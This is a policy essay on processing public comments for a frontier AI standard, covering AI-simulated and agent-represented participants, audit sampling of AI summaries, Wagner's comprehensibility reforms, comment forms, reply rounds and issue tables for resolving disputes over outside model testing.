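Survey researchers have tried using models to simulate many respondents. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the simulated answers came close to the public's average but missed much of the variation. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that simulated members of a social group often gave nearly identical opinions, and that minority views could vanish. Simulated respondents are therefore least reliable for unusual views, which are the ones a consultation most needs to discover.

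Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a more defensible arrangement, in which an AI agent interviews a real person and then represents that person in a discussion with other agents. Their study had 746 participants, who divided a budget among priorities in AI safety. Each participant tried three processes in random order:

- joining a discussion with four AI agents directly
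- sending an agent to the discussion after an interview
- giving an interview to a single model, which wrote the budget alone

On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for joining directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. By this measure, agents closed a little over half the gap between the single model and direct participation. The paper reports that they closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire.

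Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt "steamrolled". But satisfaction does not measure whether the final text reflected what people wanted, and even the direct discussion included only one human.

The researchers examined influence in 5,947 further discussions, all with simulated people. A person's preferences had more effect on the budget if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later or stated its preferences in numbers. The effect of message length resembles the problem Wagner described in rulemaking, since a party could gain influence by telling its agent to write more. A limit on message length would be easy to enforce here, but participants would also need equal access to good models, because agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the others.

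In an earlier experiment, agents representing simulated people drafted rules in ordinary language and agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces the agents to disagree. Wording a frontier AI standard often involves no such constraint, so simulated participants might approve a provision that real developers and campaigners would fight over. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. A standards body could use them to prepare better questions, but should keep the agents' answers separate from the submissions it receives.

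### How much a clean audit proves

Suppose a body has 10,000 real submissions, and staff check a random sample of 300 and find that the model captured every claim. The model could still have missed claims in other submissions. If it had missed a claim in a share *p* of all submissions, the chance of finding no omissions in the sample would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent (0.0099).

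If staff found no omissions in a sample of 300, they could say with 95 percent confidence only that no more than about 1 percent of submissions had lost a claim, or up to 100 out of 10,000. When no omissions are found, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the sample size, here 3/300. If staff found one omission, the limit would rise to about 1.6 percent.

Lowering the limit takes much more work. Reading 300 submissions at half an hour each takes 150 hours. To show that no more than 10 of the 10,000 summaries had lost a claim, staff would need to check a sample of about 2,600 and find no lost claims. That would take one person about 1,300 hours, or more than 32 working weeks.

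The overall omission rate can also be low when the rate is high among the submissions that matter most. If 500 of the 10,000 are long technical documents, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Even if the check finds no omissions in those 15, as many as 18 percent of the technical documents, or about 90, could have omissions in their summaries. The body should therefore sample technical submissions separately and check more of them.

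A summary might leave out the only submission that explains why a safety test fails. A random sample of 300 submissions would have a 3 percent chance of including that one. Missing it would barely change the measured omission rate, but the standards body might adopt a test that doesn't work.

Staff need to look for such objections directly. They could start with submissions from which the model extracted few or no claims, those that several models labelled differently, those with tables or appendices, and files that software can't read. In the SNAP docket, 13 comments were scanned attachments from which the software recovered about 15 characters of garbled text. The method that identified unusual opinions about tariffs could add more candidates. But it also picks out comments that are merely odd, such as one about using AI to brew kombucha in the study of AI's effects on people's lives, so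 someone with technical knowledge would have to identify the important ones.

This search can't replace the random sample, because a deliberately chosen set of submissions doesn't give a fair estimate of the overall omission rate. Staff could test how well the search works by adding a technical objection to private copies of 20 submissions, running the copies through the same software, and counting how many of the objections reach the people drafting the standard.

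## Would comprehensibility review and required summaries help?

Staff would have fewer buried objections to look for if commenters stated their claims clearly. Wagner's 2010 article ends with reforms meant to bring this about, and she returned to the subject in *Incomprehensible!* (2019), written with Will Walker. In *Incomprehensibility and the Law* (2020), a summary of the book's argument for The Regulatory Review, she writes that US law is now fairly good at making powerful parties hand over information but regularly skips the next step of making sure the people who need it can understand it.

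In a comprehensibility review, someone checks whether the people meant to use a document can understand it, and there are consequences if they can't. Without consequences, the check may achieve little. The political scientist Rachel Potter writes in The Regulatory Review that earlier laws encouraging plain English in rulemaking seem to have failed. The Plain Writing Act of 2010, for example, doesn't cover the text of regulations, and courts can't enforce it. Replying to critics in the same publication, Wagner argues that such laws fail because they don't make writers responsible for whether readers understand the main message. A writer who would rather be unclear can easily get around them.

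### Wagner's reforms

Wagner's proposals differ in who has to be clear, who judges, and what happens to a writer who fails.

| Proposal | Who must understand | Who judges | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page limits and data checks on comments (2010) | Agency staff and other commenters | The agency, with some help from courts | Not specified |
| Clear explanations of rules (2010) | Lawyers and law students in the field | A court | The agency must explain the rule again |
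| More deference to clear rules (2019) | People the rule affects | A court | The agency gets less benefit of the doubt |
| A first draft written without outside pressure (2010) | Regulatory experts from other fields | Peer reviewers or an advisory group | The drafters' reputations suffer |

Wagner thinks a rule is clear enough if an environmental lawyer, or even a law student, can grasp most of EPA's explanation after a few hours. She doesn't expect the general public to understand it. If a court sent an unclear rule back, she estimates that the agency could fix the explanation in a month or two. She admits that this approach has a serious weakness, because courts would send a rule back only after the agency had finished it, when a clearer text no longer helps people to comment. Sending back a proposed rule instead would require a new comment period and give opponents another way to cause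 delay.

The book adds that the law should stop rewarding unclear writing. Yale Journal on Regulation's *On Wendy Wagner’s Fascinating New Book Incomprehensible!* gives two examples of doctrines she would change: the rule that parties lose objections they don't raise, and the rule that agencies must consider every comment. Presumably an agency could then give less attention to an objection that a commenter had buried among dozens of others.

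Other reforms deal with people who are missing from the record. In 2010 Wagner proposed a change for cases where one side had dominated the process, perhaps by ten to one. Courts would review the rule more strictly if an underrepresented group sued, and would strongly presume that the agency was right if the dominant side sued. Agencies would then have a reason to seek out absent groups. But a group might hold back its comments to get the stricter review, and people who had filed nothing would normally have no right to sue. Wagner would require latecomers to show good faith and would allow some absent parties to sue.

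She also suggests that an agency appoint an advocate for unrepresented people, or have an expert committee check whether it considered their interests. In the most unbalanced cases, an administrative judge could make a binding decision after hearing the agency and an advocate argue over the rule. Congress already gives small businesses an ombudsman and advocates. A frontier AI standards body could similarly appoint an official to advocate for people affected by AI incidents.

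Wagner proposes that a small team inside the agency write a "pre-proposal" from the statute alone, with no contact with companies, campaigners, agency lawyers or political appointees. The agency would publish it with the reviewers' comments and later explain any significant departures from it. This conflicts with the advice of Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, who want agencies to consult widely before drafting. For frontier AI, a team that never spoke to developers might well propose a test that nobody can run. But its draft would let outsiders see what changed after developers became involved, which would help with the problem of influence before the public draft.

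Most of these reforms depend on courts, which rarely review voluntary guidance, so a body like NIST would have to impose consequences on itself. These would differ for the draft, the submissions and the replies.

### Reviewing the draft, the submissions and the replies

The body should check that the draft is clear first, because one unclear provision can produce many unnecessary comments. Suppose a draft gives an outside tester "30 days" to examine a model. The body could show the provision to ten people from developers, testing firms and public interest groups, and ask when the 30 days begin. If six say when the tester gets access and four say when the contract is signed, the body should rewrite the provision before publishing it. Otherwise some commenters will object to a rule that the drafters never intended.

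This resembles legal scholar Lauren Willis's "consumer confusion audits", which Wagner recommends for finding and penalising sellers' failures to communicate. Asking readers to use the information tests comprehensibility better than counting long words does, because a provision can be short and plainly worded but still ambiguous.

A submission's readers are the staff and the other commenters. Someone who did not write the submission should be able to identify each request, the reason for it and the provision it concerns. If they can't, the body could ask the author for a clearer version within a week. If none arrives, staff could publish their best interpretation and mark it as uncertain. This would penalise a lay commenter much less than discarding the submission would.

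A comprehensibility review would check whether each commenter can tell from the reply what the standards body decided and why. A reply that said only "We considered this comment" would fail because it gives no decision. The body could have someone outside the drafting team read the replies and return any that fail, then delay publishing the final standard until the drafting team has rewritten them. ANSI already requires its committees to give each objector a decision with reasons, so there the review would add only a check on whether objectors can understand those reasons.

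### Page limits and required summaries

Wagner's case for page limits relies partly on the experience of appeal courts, which also limit the attachments to a brief and the time for oral argument. Someone from a trade association told Coglianese that EPA's proposals and the association's comments had filled about a foot and a half of shelf. The court's page limit forced the case down to 100 pages. Many of the original issues fell away over the years, and the speaker admitted that on some of them "we were just whining" and had no better approach to offer EPA. Another lawyer thought a brief had failed partly because it raised so many technical issues that a simple one got lost.

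These are two people's recollections, and lawyers write an appeal brief after years of argument have shown them which issues matter. A commenter with 30 days to respond to a new draft may not yet know which ones do. Still, the interviews suggest that long records contain claims that even the people who made them don't think are worth defending.

A page limit would save at most a moderate amount of time. Cutting eighty technical submissions from twenty pages to ten would save about 133 hours at ten minutes a page, though authors might write more densely and slow the readers down. The standards body should exclude data and methods from the page count, so that developers have no excuse to omit them.

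A required one-page summary would also save time, because staff could read all eighty in about 13 hours and then send each full submission to a colleague who knows the subject. The summary should list every request, the provision it concerns, the main reason for it and the page where the evidence appears. Wagner argues that participants can usually condense their own material with less effort than anyone else. Their summaries are also less likely to misstate what they meant than summaries written by a stranger or a language model.

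Commenters also have reasons to write misleading summaries. A company might emphasise a popular argument about safety in its summary and leave a request for a broad exemption on page 60. The standards body could discourage this by treating the summary as a complete list of requests and owing no separate reply to any request left out. Commenters would then have a strong incentive to list every request, although an agency making a binding rule might still have to answer a significant point it found in the full text.

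### Structured forms

With a structured form, commenters separate their claims before they send them. ISO's comment template has one row for each comment, with columns for the clause, the type of comment (general, technical or editorial), the comment itself and the proposed change. A last column is for the secretariat's observations, so the same file can hold both the claim and the reply. NIST's 2021 template was similar.

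The EU's AI Office used a more elaborate form for the first draft of its code of practice. Respondents could give each measure one of four ratings, ranging from removing it entirely to "close to where it needs to be". They could then explain the rating, suggest an improvement and propose a performance indicator. The ratings are easy to count but hard to interpret on their own, because a developer who wants a measure weakened and a campaigner who wants it strengthened could both ask for substantial edits.

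The form also had strict length limits. Each box on transparency and copyright held 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 words. The boxes on the classification of systemic risks and the first measures on risk assessment held 500 characters, or about 80 words, though these were probably some of the hardest subjects in the code to discuss briefly. Someone who thought large-scale discrimination should stay on the mandatory list had about 80 words to explain why and another 80 to propose a wording.

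Respondents could upload documents, but the European Commission form included a warning that uploaded material should also appear in the text boxes to make sure that the relevant chairs engaged with it. The warning is in the copy completed by one trade association, ACT | The App Association. A university with a ten-page analysis of a risk test would have had to choose the 80 words the chairs were most likely to need.

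The association ACT used the form to comment in some detail on documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on a model, and its comments were easy to connect to those measures. It left the boxes for most copyright sub-measures empty, as the instructions allowed. But it put nearly the same paragraph about documentation in three boxes, one of which asked for a performance indicator. One respondent isn't enough to judge how well the form worked overall, but ACT's answers show that separate boxes don't guarantee separate claims.

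The process's rules kept the answers confidential, so the form helped the chairs more than anyone else. If a developer told the chairs that a test was too expensive, an outside tester who charged much less might not learn of the claim in time to dispute it.

### Reply rounds at three agencies

A reply round gives commenters a short period after the deadline to answer one another. The best evidence on it comes from *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021). *Deliberative Rulemaking* studied 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009, comparing EPA rules requiring companies to test chemicals, workplace standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and FCC broadcasting rules.

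| | EPA | OSHA | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| When most recorded contact took place | Before the proposal | During the comment period | After the comment period |
| Industry's share of comments | 89% | 66% | 67% |
| Average issues per rule | 13 | 45 | 8 |
| Most issues in one rule | 71 | 213 | 37 |

The FCC often starts with open questions and publishes further notices as it settles some issues and defers others. It also invites participants to reply to each other. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the replies may discourage commenters from raising every possible criticism, because opponents would quickly expose the weak ones. The FCC could then concentrate on the points still in dispute.

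However, OSHA also lets participants respond to each other. They can cross-examine witnesses at hearings and make further submissions afterward, yet OSHA's rules raised by far the most issues. Wagner and colleagues attribute the difference partly to OSHA's lack of focus and to hearings that can last for months. A reply round alone is therefore unlikely to explain the FCC's low figure.

Part of the difference may also come from how the agencies divide their work. The FCC issued six separate orders in its proceeding on low-power FM radio. If each had involved the FCC's average of about eight issues, the proceeding would have involved about 49, slightly more than OSHA's average for a whole rule. Dividing a subject still helps a small group that can follow only a few issues at a time, but it doesn't mean participants have raised fewer issues in total.

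OSHA's rule on concrete and masonry is better evidence of what an exchange between commenters can achieve. Employers and unions reached a compromise on when free-standing masonry needs support, and OSHA adopted it even though its own experts had recommended something else. Staff reading separate comments might have missed that compromise. Expert testimony also persuaded OSHA that ordinary engineers and architects were unlikely to consider the loads on a partly built structure, so it required approval from someone qualified in structural design.

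The EPA rules are the closest of the three to a frontier AI testing standard, because they specified how companies should test their own products. EPA negotiated the rules' main features with manufacturers before publishing a proposal. In one case, dozens of letters, meetings and calls came before the proposal, and only two commenters then raised issues during the comment period, 71 in all. A reply round would have added little because hardly anyone else was taking part.

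The study also weakens part of Wagner's original argument for filters. The agencies rejected most comments, except on OSHA's safety rules, and EPA rejected most industry requests even when nobody opposed them. Wagner and colleagues conclude that neither the amount of material nor the threat of lawsuits made the agencies give in to one-sided comments. But they could not measure what companies gained before the agencies proposed the rules, when EPA did most of its negotiating. On this evidence, filters on written comments may save staff time but do little to reduce industry's influence.

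Reply rounds can also favor groups with more money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reported that the expense of replying put some poorly funded groups at a disadvantage at the FCC. More than half of the FCC's recorded private contacts came after the comment period, so companies with money and patience could keep arguing after others had stopped. A frontier AI body could limit replies to two weeks and to claims that commenters dispute, and stop private meetings on those claims at the same time.

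### Summaries of private meetings

The FCC requires people who lobby it privately to put a record of the contact in the docket once the proceeding has a number. GAO examined hundreds of these records from four proceedings and found most of them informative enough. The legal scholar Philip Weiser found some too vague for outsiders to learn much from them. The requirement also may not cover meetings held before the FCC assigns a number.

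A useful meeting summary would name the participants, the provisions they discussed, what each party asked for and the evidence it provided. Others could respond to "asked for a ten-day testing period and presented logs from four releases", even if the logs had to stay secret, but not to "discussed testing requirements". Wagner recommends recording all contacts instead of limiting their number, because a company could get around a limit by sending its trade association or a subsidiary.

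### Five submissions on outside testing

An invented case shows what these procedures could add. A draft standard requires that, before releasing a frontier model, a developer must give an outside tester 30 days to test it for dangerous abilities. Five submissions disagree about the provision:

- A large developer wants ten days, because in its last four releases outside testers found no serious faults after day eight.
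- A biosecurity institute wants testers to keep the details of biological tests secret, because some published tests reveal laboratory steps.
- A start-up has two quotes of about $300,000 per model and wants small developers to be able to share a tester.
- A consumer group wants the standards body to choose the tester and publish all results. It attaches a contract that let a developer block publication.
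- A university laboratory says that the tests are not reliable enough for a pass mark. Two teams ran the same test on the same model and got scores of 20 and 55 percent, because one team gave the model better tools.

A poor summary might read: "Views on outside testing were mixed. Some commenters raised concerns about timing, cost and confidentiality." Both sentences are true, but they omit the independence of testers, the reliability of the tests and the changes commenters wanted.

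An issue table would keep this information together:

| Issue | Request and author | Evidence | Dissent | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Large developer: ten days | Logs from four releases, shown to staff in confidence | University laboratory: 60 days, since better-equipped testers find more | Keep 30 days. The logs don't show what the testers missed |
| Secrecy | Biosecurity institute: withhold details of biological tests | Two published tests that reveal laboratory steps | Consumer group: publish everything | Publish overall results, but withhold hazardous details |
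| Cost | Start-up: let small developers share a tester | Two quotes of about $300,000 | Consumer group: a shared tester may depend on repeat business | Accept, if the body approves the tester |
| Independence | Consumer group: the body should choose the tester | A contract that let a developer block publication | Large developer: few testers understand its systems | Partly accept. Developers choose from an approved list and can't block publication |
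| Validity | University laboratory: no pass mark | Scores of 20 and 55 percent on the same test | Large developer: imperfect tests still catch serious faults | Accept for now. Testers report scores and methods, and the body reviews this in a year |

The university's evidence affects the developer's claim about timing. If testers with poor tools miss dangerous abilities, the developer's logs show only when those testers stopped finding faults. They might have found more with better tools or more time. Readers can see this connection when the rows are side by side, but could easily miss it if the two claims were in separate summaries.

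With the table, each party can find its claim, see who disagreed, and criticise the reason the body gave. An outsider can also see that the evidence on timing is confidential and ask who checked it. The table doesn't settle the disputes, and someone could still reasonably prefer 60 days or reject the shared testers.

### Letting commenters correct the table

The body should publish the issue table with draft replies so that commenters can check it, just as they would check machine-made entries. Suppose the first version had said that the university laboratory "opposes outside testing before release". The laboratory could point out that it objects only to a pass mark. The start-up might notice that staff had recorded its quotes as the total cost, when they covered only biological tests.

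Corrections should be limited to what a submission said. If people could add new evidence when making corrections, some would save their best argument until nobody had time to answer it. When a commenter discovers an important new fact, the body could reopen the relevant row to everyone.

Checking corrections should be manageable. If 40 of 80 commenters each send three corrections, and each correction takes 15 minutes to check, staff will need 30 hours. Commenters who don't respond may lack time, so their silence doesn't show that an entry is accurate.

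### Small groups and claims that fit no provision

Forms and summaries take work to complete, and a large company can hand that work to its lawyers. The EU form carried a warning that it was long, and civil society groups with one or two people working on the code had 14 days to complete it. A form could therefore drive away the groups that Wagner wants to keep in the process.

The body can avoid much of this by making the requirements depend on length. For instance, it could accept up to three pages of ordinary prose, require a one-page summary for longer submissions, and require a full table of claims for anything over twenty pages. A nurse describing how an AI agent disrupted her hospital's records would then have no form to fill in, while a trade association submitting 200 pages would have to set out its claims in a table. The body would need to count submissions from affiliated companies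 together, so that the association couldn't avoid the requirements by dividing its 200 pages among its members.

Some groups will still have complicated claims and little help. The standards body could pay for staff or a university law clinic to turn an interview into a submission, with the author approving the final text. Wagner also suggests subsidies and prizes for comments that serve the public interest, including competitions for law students. She would tie subsidies to obscure technical rules, because groups are likely to comment on prominent ones anyway. For example, a standards body could pay for work on testing methods, but not for another general statement about AI policy.

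A form organised by provision also works poorly when the draft omits a subject. For example, a union might argue that outside testers should examine a model's effects on workers, even though the draft has no provision on this. The EU form partly addressed this problem by asking respondents which measures they would add and allowing them 2,000 characters on the draft as a whole. An issue table also needs a section for missing provisions, and the body should reply to those claims as it does to the others. "Outside the scope of this draft" may be a fair reply if the body explains how it chose the scope.

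### Skilled writers

A firm with good lawyers will probably write a better one-page summary than a volunteer. Page limits would reduce the firm's advantage in volume but could make its advantage in skill more important. However, skilled firms already have this advantage in long submissions, and their opponents would have less to read before answering a short one.

The body can limit the effect by using submitters' summaries only to find and sort claims. Staff would write the issue table from the full submissions, in the same neutral style for everyone. In the outside-testing example, the rows for the large developer and the consumer group are about the same length, however well each party wrote. Any remaining advantage would come from the evidence, and that is harder to object to, provided someone can check the evidence.

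Potter argues that rules create winners and losers, and that the parties often don't trust each other or the agency, so some will keep using obscurity for their own purposes even after the law changes. She adds that agencies can manipulate consultation and timing. A body that had already chosen the 30-day period for other reasons could still fill an issue table with clear, plausible replies. Dated versions of the table would make this somewhat harder to hide, because outsiders could see whether the body ever reconsidered a reply after new evidence arrived.

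### Content that is hard to simplify

Simple language can be wrong. In her reply to critics, Wagner discusses an argument by the legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky that plain-language rules sometimes lead the US tax authority to leave out details taxpayers need. The same could happen in a summary of an AI test. "The test is unreliable" is easier to read than "two teams got different scores because they gave the model different tools", but it leaves out what staff would need to know to improve the test.

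Another critic, Omri Ben-Shahar, argues that many transactions are complicated by nature, and that some people won't understand them however well a company explains them. Wagner replies that much complexity is avoidable. She cites Oren Bar-Gill's finding that mobile phone companies offered consumers over ten million combinations of plans and extras, partly as a deliberate strategy. She also says Ben-Shahar confuses effective communication with simplification. An effective message may need to be long and detailed, with different versions for different readers.

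For a frontier AI standard, the safest approach is to keep three linked levels: a table entry for people deciding what to read, a summary with all the conditions, and the full technical text. The reviewer should ask a lay reader whether the summary makes sense and a specialist whether it would lead to a wrong decision. If a claim can't fit on one page without an error, the standards body should allow more space. A clearly written claim about a testing method can still be false, so staff may need to hire someone who understands the method.

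### Whether a body may refuse a submission

The Center for Progressive Reform essay points out that the APA entitles people to submit their views, so an agency making a binding rule would risk a lawsuit if it threw away a long comment for lacking a summary. Wagner considers a free-speech challenge to page limits possible but unlikely to succeed, because courts have long accepted limits on briefs as a practical necessity. That reasoning doesn't answer the objection based on the APA.

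An agency could reduce the legal risk by asking for a summary but not requiring one. It would keep and consider every submission in the docket, but reply to each row separately only when a commenter had used the form. It would answer other significant points in groups, as agencies do now. It would probably need Congress or the courts to change the doctrines that Wagner criticises before it could ignore badly organised comments.

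NIST has more freedom with voluntary guidance than ANSI committees have with their standards, and could set a page limit in its next request for comments. ANSI committees have a duty to each objector, so a required summary is safer for them than a page limit. Even then, the committee should help an objector who can't write a summary instead of rejecting the objection.
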